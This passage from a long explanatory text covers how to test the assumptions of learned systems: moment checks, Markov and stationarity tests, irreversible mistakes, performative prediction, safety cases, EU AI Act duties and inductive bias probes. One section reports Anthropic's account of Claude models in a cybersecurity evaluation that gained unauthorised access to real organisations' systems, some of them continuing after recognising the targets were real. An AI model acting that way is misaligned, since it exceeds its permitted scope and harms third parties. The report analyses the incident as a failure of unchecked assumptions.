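Matching moments are enough because two polynomials can enclose the half-space. Let *f* be the best half-space. For a suitable *k*, there are polynomials *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of degree *k* with *p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *f* ≤ *p*<sub>2</sub> at every input and an average gap of at most *ε* between them for Gaussian inputs. The average of a polynomial depends only on moments, so if the data have the Gaussian's moments, the average gap is at most *ε* for the data too, even if the data are not Gaussian. Since *f* lies between the two polynomials, *p*<sub>1</sub>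 is within *ε* of *f* on average.

The average distance of *f* from the labels is its error rate, so the average distance of *p*<sub>1</sub> from them is at most that error plus *ε*. The polynomial *p* found in the second step is at least as close on average. If we chose the cut-off at random, the chance of a mistake on any example would be at most |*p*(*x*) − *y*|. The best cut-off therefore gives an error of at most that of *f* plus *ε*, apart from sampling error.

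A distribution can pass the check and still be far from Gaussian. The first six moments of a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. A feature that equals 0 with probability two thirds, and √3 or −√3 with probability one sixth each, takes only three values but matches the first five moments. Its sixth moment is 9, so it would fail a check up to degree six.

The check has to be strict because a half-space depends on the inputs only along one direction, and a moment along that direction combines many mixed moments. In Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's proof, errors in the mixed moments of degree *k* can add up to *d<sup>k</sup>* times the tolerance, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features and degree four, a tolerance of one millionth on each mixed moment guarantees only that the error in the moment along a direction is at most 0.01.

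The running time is about *d* raised to the power 1/*ε*², apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the method without the check takes about as long. Theorists call this efficient because it is polynomial in *d* for any fixed *ε*, but in practice it is enormous. For *ε* = 0.1, with constants set to one, the polynomials have degree 100, and ten features have about 47 trillion moments up to that degree.

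### Classes of distinguishers

Bun and colleagues isolate what the check on moments accomplishes. They measure the difference between two distributions *P* and *Q* by how well a limited set *F* of yes-or-no functions can tell them apart:

$$\text{dist}_F(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in F}\big|P(f(X)=1)-Q(f(X)=1)\big|$$

They call this the fooling distance. If *F* contains every function, the distance equals total variation, and testing is infeasible. If *F* contains only half-spaces, the pool of a billion Gaussian draws is very close to a Gaussian, because every half-space contains nearly the same share of each.

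The number of examples needed to test whether an unknown distribution matches a given one then depends on *F* and no longer on the number of possible inputs. It is at most about the VC dimension of *F* divided by *ε*². Half-spaces on 256 features have VC dimension 257, so roughly 100,000 examples are enough for *ε* = 0.05 if the constant factor is one.

Bun and colleagues also show how to turn any testable learner for a class into a tester for the fooling distance and, conversely, how to turn testers into testable learners that may ask for the labels of inputs they choose. This second conversion gave the first testable learners that return a half-space or decision tree. Earlier methods returned a cut-off polynomial or something similar.

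### Shifted inputs and noisy labels

In 2024, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan extended testable learning to distribution shift. Their learner receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs, and either returns a hypothesis with low error on the new inputs or returns none. It must return one if the old and new inputs have the same distribution.

This is consistent with the result of Ben-David and colleagues, whose learner could not tell whether the even-numbered points were all 0s or all 1s. The new guarantee still assumes that one classifier in the class does well on both old and new data, which rules out the case where they are all 1s. From the unlabelled new inputs, the learner can tell only whether they fall where the old examples do not determine the label.

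*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example of how many unlabelled inputs such a check needs. Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs, and all but at most 100 have the same label. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner that sees one label and always repeats it has an expected error of about 2% or less. But the error could be far higher if the inputs came mostly from the exceptions.

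The learner could detect this from repeated inputs. Among 100 draws, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5 if the draws come from all 10,000 inputs and about 50 if they come from only 100. Ten draws are too few, because ten draws from only 100 inputs would contain no repeat about 63% of the time. The learner therefore needs one example to achieve the low error but around 100 to certify it. Dughmi and Pour prove that a learner that doesn't know the input distribution in advance can come close to the best certifiable error if it gets roughly the square of the number of examples, and that in general no learner can do much better.

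Other work adds assumptions about the labels. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) considers labels that follow a half-space except for random errors, whose probability may vary from input to input but stays below some limit under one half. For example, a clerk might misread smudged digits more often than clear ones. The learner must accept if both the inputs and the noise are as assumed, and whenever it accepts, it returns a certificate that its error is close to the best possible. An earlier paper covered only half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

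### Testers that may abstain

Before training a linear classifier, an engineer might want to know whether any half-space fits her data. Existing testers can check this efficiently if the inputs are Gaussian, but their answers have no guarantee of being correct otherwise. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's idea to such testers by allowing a third answer, "abstain". The tester must not abstain when its assumption holds, and when it answers yes or no, it must be right with high probability even if the assumption is false. A companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), calls the third answer "Tantrum".

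The table shows the number of examples or queries for *d* features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In a query, the tester chooses an input and receives its label. A conjunction outputs yes only if certain features have certain values, and a monotone function never changes from yes to no when a feature increases.

| Property tested | Assumption taken on trust | Tester may abstain | No assumption |
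|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, with queries | 1/*ε* | 1/*ε* | *d*<sup>1/3</sup> |
| Conjunction, examples only | log *d* | log *d* | *d* |
| Half-space, with queries | Independent of *d* | At most *d*<sup>2/3</sup> | *d* |
| Half-space, examples only | *d*<sup>1/2</sup> | At least *d*<sup>2/3</sup> | *d* |
| Monotone function, with queries | *d*<sup>1/2</sup> | Between 2<sup>*d*^(1/4)</sup> and 2<sup>*d*^(1/2)</sup> | 2<sup>*d*</sup> |

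The protection requires almost no extra resources for conjunctions but exponential resources for monotone functions, even though the tester only has to detect that something is wrong with its inputs.

Half-spaces lie in between, and testing for them can take more examples when a distributional assumption is even slightly violated. Older testers rely on an average that is largest for half-spaces only if the distribution looks the same in every direction. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* proves that if the inputs are still Gaussian but their variance may differ between directions by some small fixed percentage, the number of examples needed rises from about *d*<sup>1/2</sup> to at least *d*<sup>2/3</sup>. With 1,000 features, it rises from about 32 to at least 100, again ignoring constants.

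The new tester measures the distance from an input to the supposed boundary in two ways. One uses the overall direction in which the labels change. The other adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and counts how often the label stays the same. For a flat boundary, the label stays the same 84% of the time at a distance of 1 and 98% at a distance of 2. If the function is a half-space, the two measured distances agree at every input. Because the tester generates the noise itself, this comparison is meaningful for any input distribution. The tester needs to check only a few properties of that distribution to keep its estimates stable.

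### What checking costs

Queries help less with testable learning. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) considers functions that depend on only *k* of *d* features. If the inputs are known to be uniform, queries make these functions learnable in time proportional to about 2<sup>*k*</sup> times a polynomial in *d*. Without queries, the best known methods take about *d* to a power proportional to *k*. For *k* = 10 and *d* = 1,000, leaving out the other factors, that is around a thousand with queries and 10<sup>30</sup> without. The paper shows that a testable learner loses this advantage, assuming that a standard problem in learning theory is as hard as researchers believe.

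Their argument uses a testable learner to test whether the labels in a data set follow a pattern or are random. The test answers each of the learner's queries with a coin toss and keeps only the examples whose label matches the toss for that input. If the labels are random, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner is not allowed to refuse and returns a hypothesis no better than guessing. If the labels follow a pattern in the class, the filtering may distort the inputs, and the learner either refuses or returns an accurate hypothesis. The learner's response therefore shows whether there is a pattern. Detecting the pattern is about as hard as learning from examples alone, and the coin tosses add no information about the labels.

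Even without queries, checking can require many more examples than learning. Monotone functions on uniform inputs with *d* features take about 2<sup>√*d*</sup> examples to learn. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that learning them testably takes a number exponential in *d*. For 100 features, ignoring constants, this is 2<sup>100</sup> examples instead of about a thousand.

### From half-spaces to networks

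The best-understood cases are far simpler than a modern network. An intersection of half-spaces, for example, is a small network with one layer of yes-or-no units and a final unit that outputs yes only if all the others do. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives a testable learner for such intersections. The learner divides the inputs into cells and uses fresh examples to check how many inputs fall into each cell, how wide the cells are and what moments the inputs have within them, before fitting polynomials. It has to accept any input distribution in a family, which is a less brittle assumption than a single Gaussian.

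One of its building blocks has only a weak guarantee. In one setting, if the best function in the class has an error of at most 35.7%, the building block's error is at most 46.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Later steps strengthen this guarantee, but the number of examples needed grows extremely fast with the accuracy and complexity required.

The reference distributions are just as unlike real data. The corner pixels of a digit are nearly always blank, so their moments are very different from a Gaussian's, and a learner that checks for Gaussian moments would reject every batch of mail. The definition allows this because it requires an answer only when the assumption holds, but an office that gets only rejections learns nothing about its digit reader.

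Bun and colleagues point out that the fooling distance can be tested with polynomially many examples even when *F* contains all circuits of a given polynomial size. This covers networks of limited size and precision, so the number of examples need not rule out such checks for them. They also study the case where both distributions are known only through examples. An office could then compare last month's images with this month's without a formula for either distribution.

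Searching all those networks for one that tells the two months apart takes too much computation, so in practice people train a network to distinguish the months, as in the test for preferred orientations. If that network fails, another of the same size might still succeed, and nobody has a feasible way to rule that out.

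## Assumptions about an environment the system acts in

Many learned systems affect what they will observe next. A program that recommends insulin doses affects the patient's next blood-glucose reading, and one that steers a car affects what its camera shows a second later. A post office that compares last month's images of mail with this month's assumes that its machine's answers have no such effect on the mail that arrives.

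When a system's actions affect its later inputs, a low error on recorded data is weaker evidence that it will work in use, because the recordings come from situations that someone else's decisions led to. If a driving program drifts towards the kerb, it gets views that a careful human driver never recorded. A digit reader that misreads one digit in a hundred still reads the other 99, but one steering mistake can lead to errors in every later decision.

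The usual framework for such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step *t*, the program observes a state *S<sub>t</sub>*, takes an action *A<sub>t</sub>* and receives a reward *R<sub>t</sub>*. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Nearly every method for finding a good policy assumes something about how the environment responds.

### Whether the current observation is enough

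The Markov property is the assumption that the current state and action contain everything in the past that helps to predict what comes next:

$$P(S_{t+1},R_t\mid S_t,A_t,S_{t-1},A_{t-1},\dots)=P(S_{t+1},R_t\mid S_t,A_t)$$

Whether it holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. One photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, but two taken in quick succession do.

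If an environment has this property and its rules stay fixed, some policy that looks only at the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Such a policy can be much smaller. If a glucose reading can take ten values, for example, a policy based on the current reading has ten entries to learn, while one based on the last 24 hourly readings has 10<sup>24</sup>.

The Markov property is a conditional independence, so testing it raises the difficulties described in the previous section. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, devised a test that works like the generalised covariance measure. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward model predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. If the Markov property holds, the product of the two models' errors should average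 close to zero.

If insulin from two hours ago still lowers glucose but the state covers only the last hour, the forward model misses part of that effect. The backward model cannot fully reconstruct the old dose either, so the two models' errors are related. The models predict sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the measurements, so that the test can detect relations that a plain correlation would miss. The test also compares errors several steps further apart. In the experiments this gave 1,800 averages, and the threshold for the largest accounts for how many there are.

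The false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as data accumulate if both models' mean squared errors shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of observations. The test also assumes that whoever chose the past actions used a fixed rule based only on the current state. This is doubtful for patients, who may take their last injection into account when deciding on the next.

Shi and colleagues applied the test to six people with type 1 diabetes, followed for eight weeks. The state contained hourly averages of glucose together with meals and exercise. They extended the state backwards one hour at a time until the test stopped rejecting. The p-values for one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours at a significance level of 0.01. This is weak evidence that four hours are enough, since the test would also have rejected four hours at a level of 0.10.

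Policies based on four hours also had the best estimated score, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. But eight hours scored −54.9, and two hours did better than three, so the ranking is probably noisy with so few patients. The method that estimated these scores itself relies on the Markov property.

In some environments, no fixed number of past observations is enough to choose the best action. In a standard puzzle, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and listening gives the correct side 70% of the time. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other gains 10. A program that uses only the latest sound should never open a door, because even the door more likely to be safe gives an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 points. If the program counts all the sounds, it can expect to gain points by opening a door once it has heard the tiger three more times on the other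 side, when its choice is 92.7% likely to be right.

In nearly all the simulated settings of this puzzle, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time at the 10% significance level. Its power fell as the state included more past sounds, because each older sound adds less information. A designer who keeps extending the state until the test stops rejecting may therefore stop because the test has lost power.

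### Whether the rules stay fixed

Stationarity is the assumption that, for a given state and action, the probability of each next state and the average reward don't change over time. If this holds, a program can pool old and new data and keep one policy.

Stationarity differs from the assumption that future inputs resemble past ones. If a treatment lowers a patient's readings month by month, a monitor for exchangeability would raise an alarm, even though each dose still has the same effect at a given reading. The effect of a dose can also change while the readings look familiar, for example if a patient becomes less sensitive to insulin and injects more to compensate.

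*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for changes in an environment over time, using data already collected. For each state and action, the method estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. These values determine the best policy. The test checks whether they changed over time by more than chance would produce, and it can detect both sudden and gradual changes.

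One of Li and colleagues' examples is a phone app that prompts newly qualified doctors to be more active. The doctors may get used to the prompts or tire of them, so a prompt that helped in the first month may do nothing or even harm later. The researchers used the test to find the most recent stretch of data without a detectable change, and learned a policy from only that stretch. They estimate that this gained about 100 steps per person per day in some medical specialties.

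The test covers only the period of the data and the actions that appear often enough in them. If the app never sent prompts during night shifts, the data contain no evidence about whether the effect of such prompts has changed.

### Whether mistakes can be recovered from

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action and make up for bad results later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires errors to be recoverable. It illustrates the problem with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A variant with a safe option shows that caution doesn't solve the problem.

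Suppose a robot earns half a point for each step it stays in a room. The room has a one-way door. If the robot goes through, it will earn either one point per step or nothing from then on. Its regret is the best possible expected total minus its own expected total.

Let *τ* be the number of steps the robot waits before going through the door, with *τ* equal to the total number of steps *T* if it never goes. If the far side is good, each step of waiting costs half a point. If it is bad, each step after going through costs half a point. The robot learns nothing about the far side while it waits, so the expected value of *τ* is the same in both cases, and the two regrets add up to

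$$\tfrac12E[\tau]+\tfrac12\big(T-E[\tau]\big)=\tfrac{T}{2}$$

Over 1,000 steps, the robot's losses in the two cases add up to 500 points, so it loses at least 250 in at least one of them. No algorithm can avoid this, and the loss grows as the run gets longer. If the door opened both ways, the robot could look once and lose at most about a point.

One common definition of regret doesn't capture the problem because it compares the learner with the best it could still do from its current position. By that definition, the regret of a robot on the bad side of the door is zero, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

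The remaining solutions rely on outside information. The designer may already know which actions are safe, or the learner may be able to ask someone. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that its average regret relative to the mentor approaches zero, and that it asks less and less often. To decide when to ask, the learner has to assume that what it learned in one state applies to similar states.

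Under this assumption, the number of steps needed to guarantee low average regret rises steeply with the number of state dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the bound on total regret after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). If constants are set to one, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps in one dimension and after 10<sup>22</sup> in ten.

A low average risk per step is also not enough if the system cannot recover from a mistake. If the chance of disaster is 1/*t* at each step *t* from 2 to 1,000, it averages about 0.65% per step and falls to 0.1% by the end, but the system has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving every step. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore aims for a total chance of catastrophe that approaches zero.

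*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but may abstain. Its cautious algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time for any fixed distribution of inputs, so the guarantee again relies on the assumption that new inputs come from the same distribution as old ones.

Engineers can't safely check recoverability by trying the actions in question. Records can show that a system recovered from the states it has visited, but they contain no evidence about actions it never tried. That evidence has to come from domain knowledge, such as which doses a pharmacologist knows to be dangerous, or from a simulator, which is only as reliable as its own assumptions about what those actions lead to.

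### Whether predictions change what they predict

A program that only makes predictions can still affect its environment if people act on them. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. A designer who assumes that predictions have no such effect can treat the data as coming from one distribution *D*, and can expect a model with low error on *D* to have the same error in use.

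Without the assumption, each setting *θ* of the model's parameters has its own distribution *D*(*θ*), the one that results from using that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss *ℓ* on the data it brings about:

$$PR(\theta)=E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model *θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on *D*(*θ*), the data distribution that results from deploying *θ*. Retraining on data from that distribution would return the same model.

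Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a road will take *θ* minutes, and drivers who see a long forecast choose another route, so the real time is 60 − 0.5*θ* minutes. After a forecast of 30 minutes, the road takes 45. The service retrains and forecasts 45, and the road takes 37.5. The next forecasts are 37.5, 41.25 and 39.4, and they settle at 40. That forecast is stable because it makes the road take 40 minutes.

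If drivers react more strongly, so that the road takes 100 − 1.5*θ* minutes, 40 is still a stable forecast, but retraining does not lead to it. Starting from 41, retraining gives forecasts of 38.5, 42.25 and 36.6, each further from 40.

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for convergence. Let *ε* measure how strongly the data respond to the model: changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most *ε*, measured as the average distance one has to shift its probability. Let *γ* be a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and *β* a maximum for how fast its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

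$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For the squared error of the traffic forecast, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1. The first group of drivers has an *ε* of 0.5 and the second has an *ε* of 1.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. If the response is abrupt, there may be no stable point. For example, a road might be empty whenever the service forecasts a jam and jammed whenever it doesn't.

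Neural networks generally violate the curvature requirement. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data distribution as depending on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more natural, since people respond to the predictions.

A stable model need not be the one with the lowest performative risk. Suppose a bank divides applicants into a riskier and a safer half, and predicts default probabilities of 0.5 + *θ* and 0.5 − *θ*. The interest rates it then charges make the real probabilities 0.7 + 0.2*θ* and 0.3 − 0.2*θ*. The stable value is *θ* = 0.25, at which the bank predicts 75% for the riskier half and 75% of them default. The value with the lowest squared error is *θ* = 1/3, at which the bank predicts 83.3% and 76.7% default. This prediction is further from the real default rate, but the resulting interest rates push default rates further from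 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore lower its squared error by driving some customers into default.

The example also shows why accuracy is a poor check on this assumption. At the stable point, the bank's predictions match the outcomes, so monitoring its errors would reveal no problem. Yet only 70% of the riskier half would have defaulted if the bank had treated everyone alike.

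A better check is to vary the predictions and see whether outcomes change. The traffic service could withhold its forecast on randomly chosen days and compare travel times. Withholding it from randomly chosen drivers would be less informative, because drivers who see the forecast also affect traffic for those who don't. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) explicitly compares deploying a system with not deploying it, a comparison that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) looks for performative drift in data streams from systems already in use.

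### Whether the situation is an exercise

Designers often let a system practise where mistakes do no harm, such as in a simulator or on an isolated network. A system that acts as though it is in such a place also assumes that its mistakes are recoverable. But it may be unable to observe whether its situation is real, especially since a good exercise is built to look real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when this assumption was false. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models asked to find hidden information on a simulated network gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a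 misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests with it.

According to Anthropic, the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise for most of each run. They responded differently once there were signs that the systems were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning, in all four of its runs, that its target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued in all four.
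- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and never revisited this.
- An internal research model concluded that the system it had entered was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have wanted.

The clocks showed the correct date. Mythos 5 presumably took the date as a sign that the environment was staged because its training data came from earlier years. If so, an assumption that the present resembles the training data supported its false conclusion about the environment.

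Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models handle such situations better. The account of what the models took their environment to be rests on their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what determined their actions. The account also comes from the models' developer, and an outside review was still under discussion when Anthropic published it.

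Even a well-supported belief that a situation is an exercise may not justify acting on that belief. If an action gains 1 point in an exercise but loses 100 in the real world, its expected result at 95% confidence that the situation is an exercise is 0.95 − 5, or about −4 points. The action breaks even only at about 99% confidence.

The people running a test can check the assumption much more easily than the model can. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the runs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope.

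### Writing the assumptions down

Engineers of automated vehicles record such limits as an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For a shuttle bus, these might be daylight, dry roads, mapped streets and speeds below 40 kilometres per hour. Outside the domain, the bus must stop or hand control to a person.

Testers can use an operational design domain to decide which conditions to test, and investigators can compare the conditions of an accident with it. Specifying the domain does not show that the system works everywhere inside it. Ten conditions with five values each have almost ten million combinations, and test drives will cover only some of them. An automated bus also has to notice when it leaves the domain, which may require recognising fog with a camera that works badly in fog.

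A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, has a separate symbol for assumptions, which are statements that the argument deliberately leaves unsupported. Readers can then see which assumptions the conclusion depends on and ask who is checking them.

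A safety case for Anthropic's tests might have argued that the models could not harm outsiders because the test machines had no internet access. The argument would have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false because the machines did have access. The models' instructions already included this assumption, but nobody had verified it.

The EU's AI Act requires some assumptions to be written down for high-risk systems that learn from data. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 10*, paragraph 2(d) requires data governance practices to cover "the formulation of assumptions", especially about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For a credit scorer, one such assumption is that past defaults measure applicants' ability to repay. In the bank example, defaults partly measure the interest rates the bank itself set.

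Other parts of the article address the environment more directly. Paragraph 2(f) calls for examining possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, for which the original date was 2 August 2026.

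Paragraph 2(d) requires providers to formulate assumptions but does not itself require them to test those assumptions. It concerns data, so a provider could comply without considering whether the system's mistakes are reversible. Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but the article sets no numerical threshold.

These documents can only include assumptions that their writers know the system makes. Anthropic could have written down and checked that the test machines were offline, but it would have been much harder to anticipate that a model would treat a correct date as evidence that its surroundings were staged.

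## Finding a trained model's assumptions from its behaviour

Engineers who cannot list a trained model's assumptions can try to infer them from its behaviour. Accuracy on the original task is a poor guide to these assumptions, because different assumptions can lead to the same predictions. For example, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravitation. Both descriptions predict where Mars will be next month, but only Newton's gives the force on it.

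Every learner needs some bias to generalize beyond its examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for a model's bias by giving it a little data from a new task and examining what it predicts for the rest. They call this an inductive bias probe.

### Random labels for known states

The probe applies to foundation models, which are pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Adapting one to a small dataset *D* produces a predictor *m<sub>D</sub>*. The researcher also needs a candidate world model, which consists of a set of underlying states and a rule *φ* that assigns each input to a state. Correct outputs depend on these states. In the board game Othello, for example, the input can be the list of moves so far and the state can be the resulting board, so two lists of moves that lead to the same board are assigned to the same state.

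When the states are distinct and the outputs are yes or no, the probe works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on a few inputs labelled according to their states.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They don't score accuracy, because the labels are random and a state missing from the sample has no right answer. Instead, they check which inputs the model treats alike. The first measure, R-IB, is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The second, D-IB, is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions:

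$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(m_D(X)=m_D(X')\mid \varphi(X)=\varphi(X')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(m_D(X)=m_D(X')\mid \varphi(X)\neq\varphi(X')\big)$$

### Two states with two inputs each

A counter starts at position 1 on a line with two positions. Each input is a pair of moves, where R means right, L left and S stay. RL and SS end at position 1, while RS and SR end at position 2. The counter's position is its state. Each of the two states has a random label, 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and an input takes the label of the state where it ends. A learner sees the labels of RL and SR and then predicts the labels of all four inputs.

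An oracle that receives the positions and a learner that follows a surface feature, the first move, both fit the two training examples, RL and SR, perfectly, but they label SS and RS differently. The oracle gives SS the label of RL, and RS the label of SR. The other learner matches sequences by their first move, so it gives RS the label of RL, and SS the label of SR.

The first-move learner always gives the two inputs at one position the labels of two different positions. These labels match half the time, so its R-IB is 0.5. Of the four pairs of inputs from different positions, two share a first move and always get the same prediction, and the other two get the same prediction half the time. The average rate of agreement is 75%, so its D-IB is 0.25.

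| Predictor | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the first move | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Oracle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures are necessary, because the constant predictor matches the oracle on R-IB and the coin-tosser matches it on D-IB.

The oracle's D-IB is 0.5 because two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues report D-IB values as high as 0.990 for Othello, which would be impossible without rescaling. Yes-or-no predictions for random pairs of inputs differ at most half the time. The Othello inputs are openings cut off after one to ten moves, and boards with different numbers of tiles are different states, so at least nine in ten random pairs have different states. The unscaled D-IB therefore can't exceed about 0.56.

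The paper gives no formula for the rescaling, and its two descriptions conflict. In the caption of the results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, but in an appendix, 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing. The caption must be correct, because the rest of the paper treats higher values as better. The simplest rescaling that fits the caption is 2 × D-IB and 2 × R-IB − 1, as in the last two columns above. Under this rescaling, a reported R-IB of 0.483 means that inputs in the same state got the same prediction 74% of the time.

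### A model trained on orbits

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Each system became one sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded weekly in half of the sequences and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and gave each bin its own token. Each position took two tokens, one per coordinate, so the dataset had 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

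The transformer's predictions for new orbits accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a baseline that predicts the planet will stay where it is.

The candidate world model was Newton's. A planet's state consists of six numbers: its mass and the star's, two for its position relative to the star and two for its relative velocity. Because these vary continuously, the probe used weighted sums of them in place of random labels, and measured how close the predictions for two inputs were across the 100 datasets:

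$$I(x,x')=-E_D\big[(m_D(x)-m_D(x'))^2\big]$$

An oracle that received the six numbers served as the comparison. If the transformer extrapolated from the same state, it would make similar predictions for any two orbits for which the oracle did. But it often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and it also made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, labelling 1% of the observations. Its predictions were poor. An oracle that predicted from the two labelled observations with the most similar states did well, so the labels were enough for a learner with the right notion of similarity.

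In a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict only the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems. They added two labelled observations from each of 1,000 test systems, so that within a system only the planet's distance from the star was left to account for. A program then searched for a short formula that reproduced the predictions. Newton's law is *F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*², where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The program found that law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples it analysed. From the transformer's predictions, it found a different formula each time, including these three:

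$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad F\propto\sin\!\big(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\big)\qquad F\propto\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$$

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. They probably read too much into the formulas. Each sample consisted of 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned model, so nothing systematic distinguished one sample from the next. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, and the search returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample best. The first formula hardly varies if masses are in solar units, because no planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The evidence that the transformer doesn't use Newton's law is still good, since the same search recovered the law from the oracle every time.

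The result was similar when they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose predictions gave the formula *F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>/*e<sup>r</sup>*.

### A line and a board game

Vafa and colleagues used two tasks whose states are easier to compare, a counter moving along a line with up to five positions and Othello games. On each task, they trained a transformer, which can look back over the whole sequence, and four other kinds of network, which read the sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move on the line, and was legal more than 99% of the time in Othello.

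The table gives the rescaled scores. The untrained networks learned the same small tasks from random weights, without pretraining.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB | Othello untrained, R-IB | Othello untrained, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
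| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.303 | 0.929 |
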